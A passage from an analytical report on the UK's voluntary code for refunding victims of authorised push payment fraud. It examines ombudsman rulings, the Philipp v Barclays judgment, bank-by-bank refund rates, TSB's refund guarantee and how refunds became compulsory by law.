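The rates for individual banks are even harder to interpret. Cavaglieri reported in *Banks wrongly denying fraud victims compensation* that customers won 86% of complaints against NatWest in 2020/21. NatWest had settled 465 complaints under the Code before an investigator gave a view, which it said inflated its rate. HSBC had settled fewer than ten this way. Starling's 80% came from 29 closed cases. The bank said this was too few to be statistically significant, in Computer Weekly's *Finance ombudsman overturns more than three-quarters of bank decisions on APP fraud*.

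Because few customers complained, the ombudsman also had less influence over the banks. If 19% of customers wrongly refused a £10,000 refund complained, and all of them won, the bank would pay back an average of £1,900 per refusal, plus interest. The real proportion was probably higher, since the survey covered fraud victims in general, and a bank also had its reputation and staff costs to consider. But a bank that looked only at the refunds would still have saved money by refusing.

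### Three disputes over the Code's exceptions

Most published decisions concern disputes that an investigator could not settle, so they are better evidence of how ombudsmen interpreted the Code than of how a typical claim ended.

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5715360*, Starling had refused to refund a customer who made several payments to a fraudster, arguing that he had no reasonable basis for believing the payments were legitimate. The ombudsman disagreed, so Starling could not rely on that exception. Starling had also suggested refunding only the third payment onwards, because the investigator thought it should have given an effective warning at that point. The ombudsman agreed that the first two payments were not large or suspicious enough to need a warning, but said Starling had misunderstood the Code, which covered all the payments.

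If the homeowner had paid the fake builder £500, then another £500, then £9,000, Starling's approach would have returned £9,000 and the Code £10,000. Starling based the refund on when the bank should have stepped in, but under the Code that made no difference to a careful customer's refund. Starling may have made a similar mistake in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6097394*, where it argued that it could not have stopped the payments because of what the customer told it when it intervened. The ombudsman still intended to uphold that complaint.

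In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5934589*, a Starling customer, Mr B, had selected "paying a bill, event, taxes or for a service" as the reason for his payments. Starling said that this was inaccurate and had made it harder to show him a relevant scam warning. It also said he should have made more checks, such as taking independent financial advice. A bank can hardly tailor a warning to a payment that the customer has described wrongly, but Mr B was describing the payment as he understood it, using a category that Starling had provided, and Starling had the burden of showing that its warning was effective. The ombudsman provisionally decided that Starling should refund him with interest.

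The Financial Ombudsman Service also ruled against some customers. In *DRN 5807612*, it decided that HSBC did not have to refund Mrs R under the Code, and in *DRN 5854997* it reached the same decision about Barclays and Mr C. Both rulings were "based on the evidence that is currently available". That qualification matters because a refusal could stand either if one of the Code's exceptions applied to the customer or if the evidence did not show that there had been a fraud.

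Banks often made the second argument about failed investments and unfinished work, which they called private civil disputes. Ombudsmen decided on the balance of probabilities whether fraud had taken place. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5692463*, the ombudsman thought it most likely that an investment business had intended to deceive its investors, and treated the loss as a scam. This standard is hard to apply to a builder who did half the work and vanished, and the answer may change when the police or a liquidator examines the company's records.

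HSBC also tried to delay some claims under clause R3(1)(c) of the Code, arguing in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5837840* that an ongoing police investigation entitled it to pause or decline an outcome. In *DRN 5598453*, the ombudsman held that a bank could not use this clause once it had refused the customer, relying partly on a letter the Lending Standards Board had sent to firms in November 2024. An ombudsman could enforce the Board's reading of the Code by adopting it, which the Board could not do itself.

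### Complaints about firms outside the Code

Abby Thomas told MPs that there was "very much a different rulebook" for firms outside the Code. With no Code to apply, an ombudsman considered whether the firm should have noticed something wrong. For example, in one of the ombudsman service's case studies from 2020/21, a customer called Joyce sent £100,000 to an unregulated broker. The service found that her bank had not asked enough questions about the transactions, and that the scam would have failed if it had. It told the bank to refund everything.

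This route was harder for customers because they could win only if the bank was at fault. The gap in the 2024 figures, 49% against 36%, is consistent with this, although the two groups may also have suffered different kinds of fraud. But staying out of the Code did not always protect a firm. In 2020/21 customers won 77% of authorised fraud complaints against Revolut, which had not signed, and 78% of those against Lloyds, which had.

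### Philipp v Barclays Bank

In February 2018 a fraudster posing as an official of the Financial Conduct Authority persuaded Dr Robin Philipp that he and his wife Fiona had to move their money to "safe accounts". The next month Mrs Philipp went to a Barclays branch twice and sent a total of £700,000, most of the couple's life savings, to two companies' accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each transfer, and she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead. A police officer had already visited the couple to warn them, but they trusted the fraudster more.

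Mrs Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that it should not have carried out her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to believe she was being defrauded. Her lawyers relied on *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, an earlier case about a company chairman who took money his company had borrowed. The judge had said that a bank must hold back a payment if it has reasonable grounds to think the order is an attempt to misappropriate the company's funds. Her lawyers argued that the same reasoning protected a customer who had been tricked into giving the order herself. In 2022 the Court of Appeal accepted that a bank could owe such a duty.

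On 12 July 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Lord Leggatt held that a bank acts as its customer's agent and has a strict duty to make the payments the customer orders promptly if the account has enough money. Its duty to take reasonable care applies only where the instruction leaves something open, for example if it is ambiguous. The *Quincecare* case fitted this rule because a chairman stealing from his company has no authority to give the order, so a suspicious bank must check that the company really wants the payment. Mrs Philipp had given the order in person and confirmed it by phone, so the bank had nothing left to check.

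Mrs Philipp's lawyers replied that she had never truly intended to pay criminals. Lord Leggatt answered that an intention based on a lie is still a real intention. The lie gave her a claim against the fraudster, but none against the bank, which had not deceived her. He added that she knew all the facts that she said should have alerted Barclays, such as the size of the payments and the unfamiliar companies receiving them. He left open whether a bank should pause a payment if it knows something that the customer does not, such as a tip from the police.

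This last argument is less convincing than the rest. Mrs Philipp knew that the money was going to an unfamiliar company abroad, but a bank that handles many frauds may understand what that suggests much better than she did. Lord Leggatt answered such objections by saying that how to share fraud losses is a question of social policy for regulators, the government and Parliament. He wrote that courts lack the means to consult widely, compare costs and design a scheme with limits and exceptions.

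The ruling left banks free to accept more responsibility by contract. Barclays' terms already allowed but did not require it to refuse a payment that it reasonably thought was connected to fraud, or one that might break a code that applied to it. Without such a term, a bank that held back a suspicious payment, as the Code sometimes required, could have breached its contract. A bank could also have written the Code's promise of refunds into its terms, so that customers could sue if it broke the promise.

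Neither the Code nor its replacement would have helped Mrs Philipp, because both excluded international payments. Her only remaining claim was that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the money after she reported the fraud, and the court thought its chance of success "seems slim". The ruling left the ombudsman as the main route to a refund for victims of fraud within the UK whose bank had refused one, and ombudsmen continued to order refunds under the Code. By then, Parliament had passed section 72 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which required the Payment Systems Regulator to make refunds compulsory for fraud over Faster Payments. The court noted that customers would not be able to enforce that scheme directly either, so a customer refused a refund under the compulsory rules would still need the ombudsman.

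## What the banks' refund figures show about coverage and discretion

Ombudsmen ruled only on refusals that customers challenged, so their decisions cannot show how much of the stolen money banks returned overall, or whether customers did better at banks that had signed the Code. The best evidence on both is two series of refund rates, one from UK Finance and one from the Payment Systems Regulator.

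### What each series counts

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) covers the whole market, including large companies and payments abroad. It counts money as returned if the victim's bank refunded it or if a bank recovered it from the fraudster's account. The regulator's figures cover only UK payments by consumers, small businesses and small charities at the 14 largest banking groups. They leave out refunds that an ombudsman ordered, because the regulator wanted to measure what banks did voluntarily. Every percentage in the table is a share of the money lost, not of cases.

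| Year | Lost, all firms (UK Finance) | Returned, all firms (UK Finance) | Lost, 14 largest groups (regulator) | Refunded, 14 largest groups (regulator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £420.7m | £174.7m (42%) | – | – |
| 2021 | £583.2m | £257.7m (44%) | – | – |
| 2022 | £485.2m | £285.6m (59%) | £389.0m | 61% |
| 2023 | £459.7m | £287.3m (62%) | £340.7m | 67% |
| 2024 | £484.0m | £271.7m (56%) | – | 60%, to 7 October |

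The drop in 2024 is hard to interpret. UK Finance's figure for that year includes nearly three months of the compulsory rules, and its *Fraud report 2025 press release* (2025) originally put the share at about 59%. Payments abroad, which the Code excluded, also grew from 6% of losses to 11%. The 60% in the Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) covers payments made before 7 October in cases that banks closed during 2024. Because that isn't a full year, the regulator did not compare individual firms with earlier years.

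The Payment Systems Regulator's *Authorised push payment (APP) scams performance report* (2024) puts signatories' refund rate for 2023 at 68%, while UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2024* (2024) puts it at 73%. The UK Finance rate is based on £256.5 million returned out of £351.0 million lost in cases that signatories closed under the Code. The amount returned includes £15.9 million recovered from fraudsters' accounts. Without it the rate is 68.5%, so recovered money may explain the whole difference. The close match could be partly coincidence, since the Code covered CHAPS payments, which the regulator did not count, and UK Finance does not mention excluding refunds ordered by an ombudsman.

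When the Lending Standards Board closed, it compared a refund rate of 73% under the Code with 28% outside it. Subtracting the Code cases from UK Finance's 2023 totals leaves £108.7 million lost and £30.8 million returned, which is 28%, so both percentages are shares of money, not of cases. The 28% includes payments abroad and the losses of larger businesses, whichever bank the customer used, so it is not the refund rate for firms that stayed out of the Code.

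### The customers the Code did not cover

By 2022 the Code covered around 90% of relevant transactions, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned. In 2023 the Code applied to 92% of the cases in UK Finance's count but only 76% of the losses.

In 2023 signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses and other firms refunded 48%, or 17% without TSB. The other firms were only four banks: TSB, Monzo, Danske Bank and AIB. The regulator did not collect refund rates from smaller firms such as Revolut and Wise, which had not signed either. TSB's share of the four banks' customer losses, calculated from these percentages, was more than two fifths, which is why including it raises the average by 31 points. Monzo refunded 17%, Danske 13% and AIB 9%, so most of the remaining losses must have been at Monzo for the average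 without TSB to be 17%.

The gap in coverage was serious for Monzo customers. Monzo fully refunded 9% of cases in 2023, while every signatory fully refunded at least 55%. But signing up the remaining large banks would have recovered only a small part of the roughly £114 million that customers of the 14 groups did not get back that year. Judging from the rounded rates, the four banks outside the Code had roughly 5% to 10% of the losses, so well over four fifths of the unrefunded money belonged to customers of signatories. Some of those customers had been careless, and the Code allowed banks to refuse them refunds.

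### Ten banks, one text

The Payment Systems Regulator named each bank in its reports. This table combines the first, *Authorised push payment (APP) fraud performance report* (2023), which covered 2022, with those on 2023 and 2024. The percentages are shares of the money each bank's customers lost.

| Banking group | Status under the Code | 2022 | 2023 | 2024, to 7 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
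| Nationwide | Signatory | 78% | 87% | 85% |
| HSBC, First Direct | Signatory | 73% | 76% | 68% |
| NatWest, RBS, Ulster Bank | Signatory | 62% | 76% | 75% |
| Santander | Signatory | 63% | 73% | 73% |
| Barclays | Signatory | 70% | 72% | 77% |
| Clydesdale, Virgin Money | Signatory | 38% | 68% | 67% |
| Lloyds, Halifax, Bank of Scotland | Signatory | 49% | 55% | 49% |
| Starling | Signatory | 37% | 48% | 55% |
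| Co-operative Bank | Left in March 2024 | 54% | 49% | 62% |
| Metro Bank | Left in March 2024 | 42% | 46% | 70% |
| TSB | Never signed | 91% | 88% | 80% |
| Monzo | Never signed | 22% | 17% | 25% |
| Danske Bank | Never signed | 20% | 13% | 24% |
| AIB | Never signed | 10% | 9% | 31% |

In 2024, refund rates among the banks still bound by the Code ranged from 49% at Lloyds to 85% at Nationwide. The gap between the highest and lowest signatory was 41 percentage points in both 2022 and 2023. At the average rates for 2023, the homeowner who lost £10,000 to the fake builder would have got back £8,700 from Nationwide and £4,800 from Starling.

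Banks' refund rates ranged from 46% to 87%, and the size of the frauds cannot explain a gap this wide. Excluding recovered money, signatories refunded 76% of losses in Code cases under £1,000 in 2023, 64% in cases between £1,000 and £10,000, and 69% in larger ones. If every bank had refunded cases of each size at those rates, each bank's overall rate would have been between 64% and 76%, whatever its mix of cases.

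Banks also differed widely in how often they shared blame with the customer. In 2022 the Co-operative Bank gave partial refunds in 40% of its cases and Nationwide in 4%. Nationwide let customers ask about a payment before making it, and refunded them in full if the payment proved fraudulent, unless staff had advised against it. In the Code's first 14 months, two unnamed banks held the customer fully liable in more than nine in ten decisions, according to Finextra's *Banks called to account over shockingly low rate of reimbursements*. Inspectors traced much of this variation to banks misreading the Code's test of the customer's conduct.

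The rates also depend on what each bank counted as fraud. The regulator found that some firms accepted cases that others rejected, including disputes with sellers. If a bank recorded the homeowner's £10,000 loss as a dispute with a builder, its fraud losses would fall by that amount and its refund rate would rise without any additional refunds. The true differences between signatories could therefore be wider or narrower than those in the table.

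### TSB's guarantee

TSB, which had the highest refund rate in 2022 and 2023, had never signed the Code. On 14 April 2019, six weeks before the Code began, it introduced its Fraud Refund Guarantee, promising to refund every innocent victim of fraud, up to £1 million per claim for payments the customer had authorised (TSB, 2019). TSB investigated each claim, but it did not refuse refunds on the grounds that a customer should have checked more carefully. It refused customers who had taken part in the fraud, and it could exclude people who abused the guarantee, for example by repeatedly ignoring safety advice.

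In evidence to Parliament's Treasury Committee, TSB (2020) said it had stayed out of the Code because its own promise gave customers more. It also objected to paying into a central fund for refunds at other banks, but did not join even after signatories could pay for their own no-blame cases.

In the guarantee's first ten and a half months, TSB refunded over 99% of push payment fraud cases and rejected the rest because it found that the customers were complicit (TSB, 2020). The average refund in 2020 was £2,725, and nearly 500 customers lost more than £10,000 each, according to TSB. In *Tackling Fraud Together* (TSB, 2022), chief executive Robin Bulloch compared the 97% of claims TSB had refunded over three years with an industry average of 42% of losses. Comparing a share of claims with a share of losses made TSB look better. More than 53% of its cases involved less than £500, according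 to *Working together to tackle the causes not just the consequences of fraud*, a TSB article on PoliticsHome. A bank with so many small cases can refund nearly all its cases and still refuse a fair amount of money.

On the regulator's measure, TSB refunded 91% of losses in 2022, including some refunds ordered by ombudsmen, then 88% in 2023 and 80% in 2024. By 2024 Nationwide had overtaken it. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5094453* describes one refusal. TSB had refunded the £4,400.62 that Ms M paid a fraudster before she visited a branch in March 2021, but it refused to refund her later payments, citing the exclusion for abuse of the guarantee. The ombudsman could see nothing more that TSB should reasonably have done that was likely to have stopped her.

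Critics expected the guarantee to make customers careless, a risk banks had raised in the consultation on the Code. TSB told the Treasury Committee that it had not seen a higher level of fraudulent claims or any sign of customers becoming less careful. Bulloch said in 2022 that claims had risen, as they had at every other bank, and that TSB's fraud losses were below the industry average.

The regulator's figures only partly support this. In 2022 TSB's customers lost £348 to push payment fraud for every £1 million they sent, the highest rate of the 14 groups. TSB was in the middle by number of fraudulent payments, at 100 per million payments. Bulloch may have been using an earlier period or including other kinds of fraud.

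Moral hazard could explain the high losses, but so could differences in how frauds are reported and recorded. Victims who expect a refund are more likely to report a fraud, and a bank that intends to pay anyway has less reason to dispute that a fraud took place. At other banks, high losses did not reliably accompany generous refunds. Metro Bank's customers lost as much per £1 million as TSB's in 2023, but Metro refunded 46% of the losses. NatWest refunded 76%, and its customers lost £92 per £1 million, about a third of TSB's rate.

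Paul Davis, TSB's director of fraud, had doubted the guarantee before he joined the bank, when he was helping to create the Code. He wrote in 2022 that paying for most fraud had made TSB concentrate on preventing it. The chief executive called a fortnightly meeting on fraud, and fraud staff spent their time stopping payments, whereas other banks employed large teams to justify refusals. TSB also reported that customers described frauds more fully because they knew they would get their money back. TSB made these claims about a product it was advertising, but the incentive is plausible, and the Code provided a much weaker version of it.

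### Where the stolen money went

Neither the Code nor TSB's guarantee did much about the firms where fraudsters held accounts. The regulator used the 14 groups' reports to work out where their customers' stolen money went. In this table, "smaller firms" means all firms outside the 14 groups, and the payments are consumer payments received through Faster Payments.

| Year | Smaller firms' share of fraud received, by value | Smaller firms' share of payments received, by value | Highest smaller firm, fraud per £1m received | Highest large group, fraud per £1m received |
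|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 37% | 15% | Clear Junction, £10,355 | Metro Bank, £696 |
| 2023 | 38% | 17% | Skrill, £18,550 | TSB, £408 |
| 2024, to 7 October | 34% | 19% | PrePay Technologies, £3,132 | TSB, £541 |

Fraud was even more concentrated among smaller firms when measured by number of payments. In 2023 they received 8% of all payments but 53% of fraudulent ones. Santander, at the low end, received £41 of fraud per £1 million. Skrill, a digital wallet company, disputed its figure, arguing that the payments were customers' transfers to accounts in their own names and concerned a wallet it had run for a former client. The regulator had received no evidence that this was always the case.

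The regulator calculated that the average fraud rate at smaller firms was 18 times the average at large ones in 2023 and 41 times in 2024. The 2023 figure is a simple average, which counts a tiny firm with a very high rate as much as a big one. Across all smaller firms combined, a pound received was about three times as likely to be fraudulent as one received by the large groups in 2023, and a little over twice as likely in 2024. A few firms made the problem look much worse than it was at the typical smaller firm.

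The regulator suggested weak checks on new accounts and poor monitoring of incoming payments as possible causes. Some firms, including ClearBank and PayrNet, provided accounts through other companies that managed the customer relationship, but the regulator still held the account providers responsible for the checks. None of the smaller firms had signed the Code, so its duties on receiving firms did not bind them.

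TSB's record shows the limits of a promise that covers only a firm's own customers. TSB's guarantee made it refund its own customers when they were the victims, but when fraudsters banked with TSB, the loss fell on another bank's customer. TSB had the highest receiving rate of the large groups in both 2023 and 2024.

### How much credit the Code deserves

The Code may not explain the whole 51-point gap between the 68% and 17% refund rates. Firms chose whether to sign, and their reasons for choosing may also have affected their refunds. TSB stayed out because it was more generous than the Code required, while a bank that disliked paying refunds had the least reason to join. Banks' customers also lost money to scams at different rates. In 2023, AIB's customers lost £38 for every £1 million they sent, and Metro Bank's lost £266. The regulator did not publish each bank's refunds by type of scam,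 so outsiders cannot adjust for differences in the scams customers fell for, such as fake investments or goods that never arrived.

Monzo and Starling are a closer comparison. Both are app-based banks, and their customers reported fraud at similar rates in 2023, at 131 and 124 cases per million payments. Starling, which had signed the code when Monzo had not, refunded a larger share of its customers' losses, by 15 percentage points in 2022, 31 in 2023 and 30 in 2024. The comparison is imperfect because Monzo's customers lost twice as much per £1 million of payments, and Starling may have signed because it was already more willing to refund customers.

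In 2021 the regulator compared an industry average of 19% of losses refunded in the first half of 2019 with 47% for the code's signatories in 2020. The campaign group Transparency Task Force called this passage "significantly misleading" in its *TTF Response to the PSRs Consultation on APP Scams* (2022). One problem is that the earlier figure covers all firms and the later one only signatories. UK Finance's revised figure for all firms in 2020 is 42%, which would make the rise about 23 percentage points, provided both figures count refunds in the same way. Because that rise covers every firm, firms' choices about signing cannot have produced it, though the threat of legislation may have contributed.

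The Lending Standards Board claimed more for the Code, citing in The Independent's *Soon-to-be retired bank transfer scam code has been a success* a rise in refunds from 23% of losses in 2018 to 73% in 2023, and a fall in the average loss from £4,200 to £1,600. The 2023 refund figure again covers only Code customers. By then, banks had also faced years of adverse ombudsman decisions and knew that compulsory refunds were coming. The average loss would have fallen anyway as small purchase scams multiplied; the regulator counted 32% more of them in 2023 than in 2022.

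The Lending Standards Board also maintained, in its *Standards & Codes*, that customers covered by the Code were less likely to be scammed. The regulator's 2022 figures do not support this. The regulator found high rates of fraud at both signatories and other banks, and concluded that Code membership did not appear to drive those rates.

Signing the code probably raised a bank's refund rate by 20 to 30 percentage points. A bank's own choices could matter as much. The refund rate at Clydesdale and Virgin Money, a signatory throughout, rose from 38% to 68% in one year.

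Metro Bank and the Co-operative Bank left the Code in March 2024, but their refund rates rose. Metro refunded 70% of losses in the period to October, against 46% in 2023, and the Co-operative Bank refunded 62%, against 49%. This suggests that signing the Code was not the main thing keeping refunds up, though the periods differ in length and part of the later one came before the two banks left. Both banks also knew that compulsory refunds would begin within months, which probably affected their decisions more than leaving the Code did.

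## Why refunds became compulsory: the documentary record

When Metro Bank and the Co-operative Bank left the Code in March 2024, Parliament had already ordered a compulsory replacement. Which? had proposed making firms liable for refunds in its super-complaint of 2016. The Payment Systems Regulator rejected the idea that December because it lacked evidence that the step was proportionate, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *PSR responds to Which? super-complaint on consumer push payment scams*. Six and a half years later, an Act of Parliament required the regulator to make refunds compulsory.

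### Who should pay when nobody was at fault

The first serious dispute under the Code was over no-blame cases, because its drafters had promised a full refund without settling who would pay for it.

Seven of the eight firms that signed at the launch paid into the temporary fund: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Metro Bank, Nationwide, RBS and Santander. UK Finance's (2019) list of contributors does not include Starling, the eighth. The fund was due to end in December 2019. On 26 July, UK Finance, acting for the seven firms, asked Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments, to make every direct member of the system pay a fee into a permanent fund.

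The fee would have been 2.9p on some outgoing payments, according to Which? (2019), which supported it. Payments under £30 would have been exempt, as would members that sent very few payments. At that rate, one £10,000 refund would have taken the fees from about 345,000 payments. The steering group that wrote the Code had consulted on seven ways of raising the money and preferred this one. Which? argued that almost 400 payment providers were outside the Code, and that sharing the cost of refunds would give all of them a reason to reduce fraud. Their customers could also have claimed from the fund, but only after complaining to the ombudsman.

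Pay.UK asked for views and received 41 responses, of which 12 supported the fee, 24 opposed it and five took no firm position. About two thirds of the payment firms were unwilling to pay the fee. Yet the vast majority of firms supported refunding customers in no-blame cases, as Pay.UK reported in *Overview of Pay.UK Decision* (2019), so the dispute was over paying for the refunds. UK Finance attributed the objections to firms that had not signed the Code.

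Their main complaint was that careful firms would subsidise careless ones. If two banks each sent 10 million payments subject to the fee, each would pay £290,000. If the first bank's customers lost £100,000 to no-blame fraud and the second's lost £480,000, the first bank would pay £190,000 more than its own customers lost and the second £190,000 less. If the first bank then improved its controls and cut its no-blame losses by £50,000, it would keep only £25,000 of the saving, because the two banks would share it. Pay.UK accepted this argument and added that a shared fund would tempt firms to classify cases as no-blame so that others would pay.

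Other objections were about principle. The seven banks wanted the new fee to repay what they had put into the temporary fund, although other firms' customers had never had access to it. Part of the money would have covered fraud over CHAPS, which Pay.UK did not run. Pay.UK also thought it wrong to use the rules of a payment system to make a voluntary scheme compulsory.

Pay.UK also doubted that it could make the contract change needed for a refund fund. All Faster Payments members sign a single contract, so any one of them could block an amendment by refusing it. Pay.UK could suspend a member for refusing a change that managed risks to the system, but a refund fund did not clearly count as such a change. Pay.UK rejected the proposal on 15 November 2019.

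Pay.UK recommended that each firm pay for its own customers' no-blame cases. This was better than the levy because a firm that prevented a fraud would keep the whole saving. In *Pay.UK response*, chief executive Paul Horlock told the company's advisory council that he believed the shared fund was deterring firms from joining the Code.

The banks took more than a year to settle the matter. They extended the temporary fund to March 2020 and then, according to Mondaq's *Payments Regulatory News, 6 March 2020* (2020), to the end of that year. In February 2021 the Payment Systems Regulator disclosed that some signatories had suggested they would stop refunding no-blame customers, and it objected to new signatories having to build a technical connection to the fund. The Lending Standards Board had promised in January to amend the Code so that firms could pay for their own cases, and it did so later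 that year.

By May 2022 the Code had ten signatories, one more than before the change. Pay.UK had expected the change to bring in many more, so funding was probably not the main reason firms stayed out.

### The regulator's warnings, and the law in its way

On 30 March 2020 Chris Hemsley, managing director of the Payment Systems Regulator, told the industry on a conference call that the Code was not working as well as he had hoped. Signatories had refunded only about 40% of the losses they assessed under it in 2019. The regulator's published slides for the call compared eight unnamed banks over the Code's first nine months. Their refund rates ranged from 6% to 63% of the money lost. Participants asked what rate he would expect. According to the notes of the call, which record no target, the regulator replied that customers should get their money back unless there was evidence that they were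 at fault.

Hemsley offered three ways forward. Signatories could apply the Code properly and settle the funding of no-blame cases. The industry could write a duty to refund into the rules of Faster Payments, with real penalties for breaking it, and let each firm choose how to fund its refunds. If neither worked, the regulator would consider acting itself.

On the Friday before the call, Pay.UK and UK Finance had written to ask for legislation because the industry could not agree. Hemsley replied that "the case for legislation has not yet been made". He thought Pay.UK could change its rules without everyone's consent and should do so if customers would benefit.

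The regulator could not have imposed refunds at that point. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, which bound the UK until the end of 2020, stopped national authorities from requiring payment firms to go beyond its terms. Under Regulation 90 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank has executed a payment correctly if it sent the money to the sort code and account number that the customer gave. The homeowner's bank had done this, so it was not liable for the £10,000. The regulator believed that no British public body could make firms pay in such cases. Leaving the EU did not change this automatically, because the 2017 regulations stayed in force until Parliament amended them.

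Baroness Ludford told the House of Lords on 11 June 2020 that she doubted this, because nobody had mentioned the obstacle when she asked about refunds the year before (Hansard, 2020). In the same session Lord Livermore asked whether the regulator had enough power to force banks to refund customers. The minister, Baroness Penn, said she believed it did, although Hemsley had told the industry the opposite ten weeks earlier.

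Hemsley's account is better supported, since the regulator kept to it for years and Parliament eventually amended the law. But ministers described the amendment as a clarification, which leaves some doubt about how firm the legal barrier had been. The barrier also constrained only public bodies, so it explains why the regulator waited but not why the banks did. The industry could have written refunds into the Faster Payments rules at any time, as the regulator pointed out again in February 2021.

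### From a proposal to an Act

That February 2021 paper, a call for views, was the regulator's first detailed proposal for compulsory refunds. By then the regulator had figures for the whole of 2020, which showed that signatories returned 38% of the losses they assessed in the first half and 49% in the second. It thought it unlikely that more than half of victims had been careless. To make firms pay, it suggested either writing a duty to refund into the rules of Faster Payments or requiring every firm to belong to a code that the regulator had approved.

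Payment firms preferred the compulsory code, and many saw it as a chance to "reset" standards so that victims bore more of the loss. Consumer groups and other respondents mostly wanted the direct duty. Both sides argued more about how banks interpreted the Code than about its text. The Payment Systems Regulator reported these replies in its November 2021 consultation paper, CP21/10, and said it had seen no evidence that the Code divided responsibility wrongly between customers and firms. It wanted firms to apply the existing terms correctly and all firms to be bound.

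At the same time, John Glen, the Treasury minister responsible, announced that the government would legislate, calling push payment fraud an "escalating risk" (Scottish Legal News, *UK ministers back new PSR plans to stop APP scams*). The regulator was already working with the Treasury on the legislation.

On 1 November 2019 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended making the Code compulsory by law, and suggested that firms consider refunding victims back to 2016 (Jones, 2019, *Lenders should backdate reimbursements to victims of economic crime*). Pay.UK welcomed the recommendation in a letter to the committee, *Pay.UK response* (2020), and pointed out that a law could cover every payment system, which its own rules could not. The committee repeated its recommendation on 2 February 2022 in *Economic Crime* (2022), calling on the government to legislate urgently.

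The UK government's *Government approach to authorised push payment scam reimbursement* (2022), published that May, set out a law that would amend Regulation 90 to make clear that a correctly executed payment did not stop the regulator from using its existing powers over fraud. The law would also oblige the regulator to publish a draft requirement within two months of the provision coming into force, and to impose one within six. Without this duty, the regulator could have kept waiting for the industry, as it had since 2016.

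The government introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill on 20 July 2022, and its refund provisions became section 72 of the Act on 29 June 2023. In September 2022, before the Bill became law, the Payment Systems Regulator published the consultation paper CP22/4, which proposed full refunds for nearly all victims and a start no later than 2024.

CP22/4 went well beyond extending the Code to everyone. Ten months earlier the regulator had seen no reason to change the balance between customers and firms, but it now proposed that banks could refuse refunds only to customers who were complicit in the fraud or grossly negligent. Its reasons were that refunds were still below half of losses, banks were getting better at sharing data, and the coming law had changed the context. It also proposed that the sending and receiving banks split the cost of refunds equally by default, because sending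 firms had paid over 95% of it under the Code.

The Treasury Committee's report *Scam reimbursement* (2023), published on 6 February, supported compulsory refunds but criticised the plan for Pay.UK to make and enforce the rules. Pay.UK's guarantors were financial firms, some of which opposed the policy. Computer Weekly reported that the committee's chair, Harriett Baldwin, compared the arrangement to "asking a fox to guard the henhouse". The report also demanded that refunds be fully in place by the end of 2023, according to Professional Security.

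In March the Payment Systems Regulator answered that, under section 55 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, it could direct Pay.UK to change its rules by a set date and take enforcement action if Pay.UK failed to do so. That June it went further in its policy statement PS23/3 by relying more on its own powers of direction. In a statement published by the Treasury Committee, the regulator described the change as consistent with the committee's recommendation. PS23/4, issued in December 2023, contained the final rules and set a start date of 7 October 2024.

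### What caused the decision

Official papers are good evidence of when an institution changed its position and what it was willing to say in public, but weaker evidence of its motives. A regulator that wants new powers has reason to stress the failings of a voluntary scheme, and ministers rarely publish the conversations that persuaded them. The Treasury and the regulator were also working on the same law, so their papers are not independent of each other. A stated reason is more convincing if it fits the timing of the decision and the kind of rule that followed.

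Low and uneven refunds meet this test best. The regulator complained about them in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and the government gave disparities between signatories as one of its two reasons for legislating. They also explain why the final rules were much stricter than the Code. If the only problem had been firms refusing to join, the regulator could have chosen the compulsory code the industry preferred. Instead, it removed most of the discretion that signatories had exercised in different ways.

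The evidence on refund levels was becoming out of date, though. CP22/4 relied on the finding that signatories refunded 46% of losses in Code cases, but the largest banking groups went on to refund 61% in 2022. The regulator's proposal may have encouraged that rise. The gap between the best and worst signatories did not close in the same way, so by the time the Act passed, the uneven refunds were a stronger reason for compulsion than the average.

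The government's other stated reason was that some firms had stayed out of the Code. This explains why the rules had to cover every firm, but it was probably not enough to produce legislation alone, because the Code already covered about 90% of the relevant transactions. Baroness Penn used that figure in 2020 to defend the voluntary approach. Few smaller firms were likely to sign. Some said they could not meet requirements such as a 24-hour helpline, though the regulator noted that this did not prevent them from giving refunds.

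The funding dispute was no longer a major part of the argument by the time ministers committed themselves. Hemsley had called it urgent in 2020, but it was not among the regulator's main concerns in CP21/10 or CP22/4, and the government did not mention it in May 2022. It influenced the outcome indirectly, by showing that firms could agree on a principle without being able to bind each other to pay for it, and by leading Pay.UK and the banks' trade association to ask for a law. The regulator also learned from it, in March 2020, to require the refund and let each firm decide how to fund it.

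The minister's promise came while losses were rising. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that customers lost £355 million in the first half of 2021, 71% more than in the same months of 2020, and that push payment fraud had overtaken card fraud. But losses had also risen by almost 30% in 2019, and in March 2020 Hemsley still saw no case for legislation. Losses then fell in 2022 while the Bill was going through Parliament, and the government's support for it didn't weaken. The 2021 surge may have made ministers act sooner, but it can't explain why they chose refunds rather than, for example, stronger duties to prevent fraud.

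Pressure from consumer groups and Parliament was nearly constant, which makes its effect hard to measure. Without Which?'s 2016 complaint, the Code might never have existed. The Treasury Committee's 2019 recommendation led to no legislation for two years, and its February 2022 report came after the minister's promise, so it cannot have prompted the promise. The committee's influence is clearest in 2023, over how the regulator used its powers, although the committee did not get the earlier date it demanded.

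The large banks did want equal rules from early on. In late 2019, when seven signatories were paying into a fund that their competitors had refused to support, UK Finance called for a law to make the Code compulsory. The large banks' support probably made it easier for ministers to legislate, since the biggest firms were not defending the voluntary system. But they had asked for the Code to apply to everyone with its many grounds for refusing refunds, and the eventual rule removed most of those grounds.

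The most likely explanation is that uneven refunds persuaded the regulator, first that firms could not be left to apply the Code themselves, and later that its exceptions had to be removed. Because some firms had not joined the Code, a rule covering all firms was the obvious choice. The surge in fraud and the banks' own request for legislation made the decision easier for ministers. Private correspondence between the Treasury, the regulator and the banks could change the weight given to each of these factors, especially the last.

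### What set the date

Refunds became compulsory 44 months after the regulator first set out its proposal. The causes of the decision explain little of that delay.

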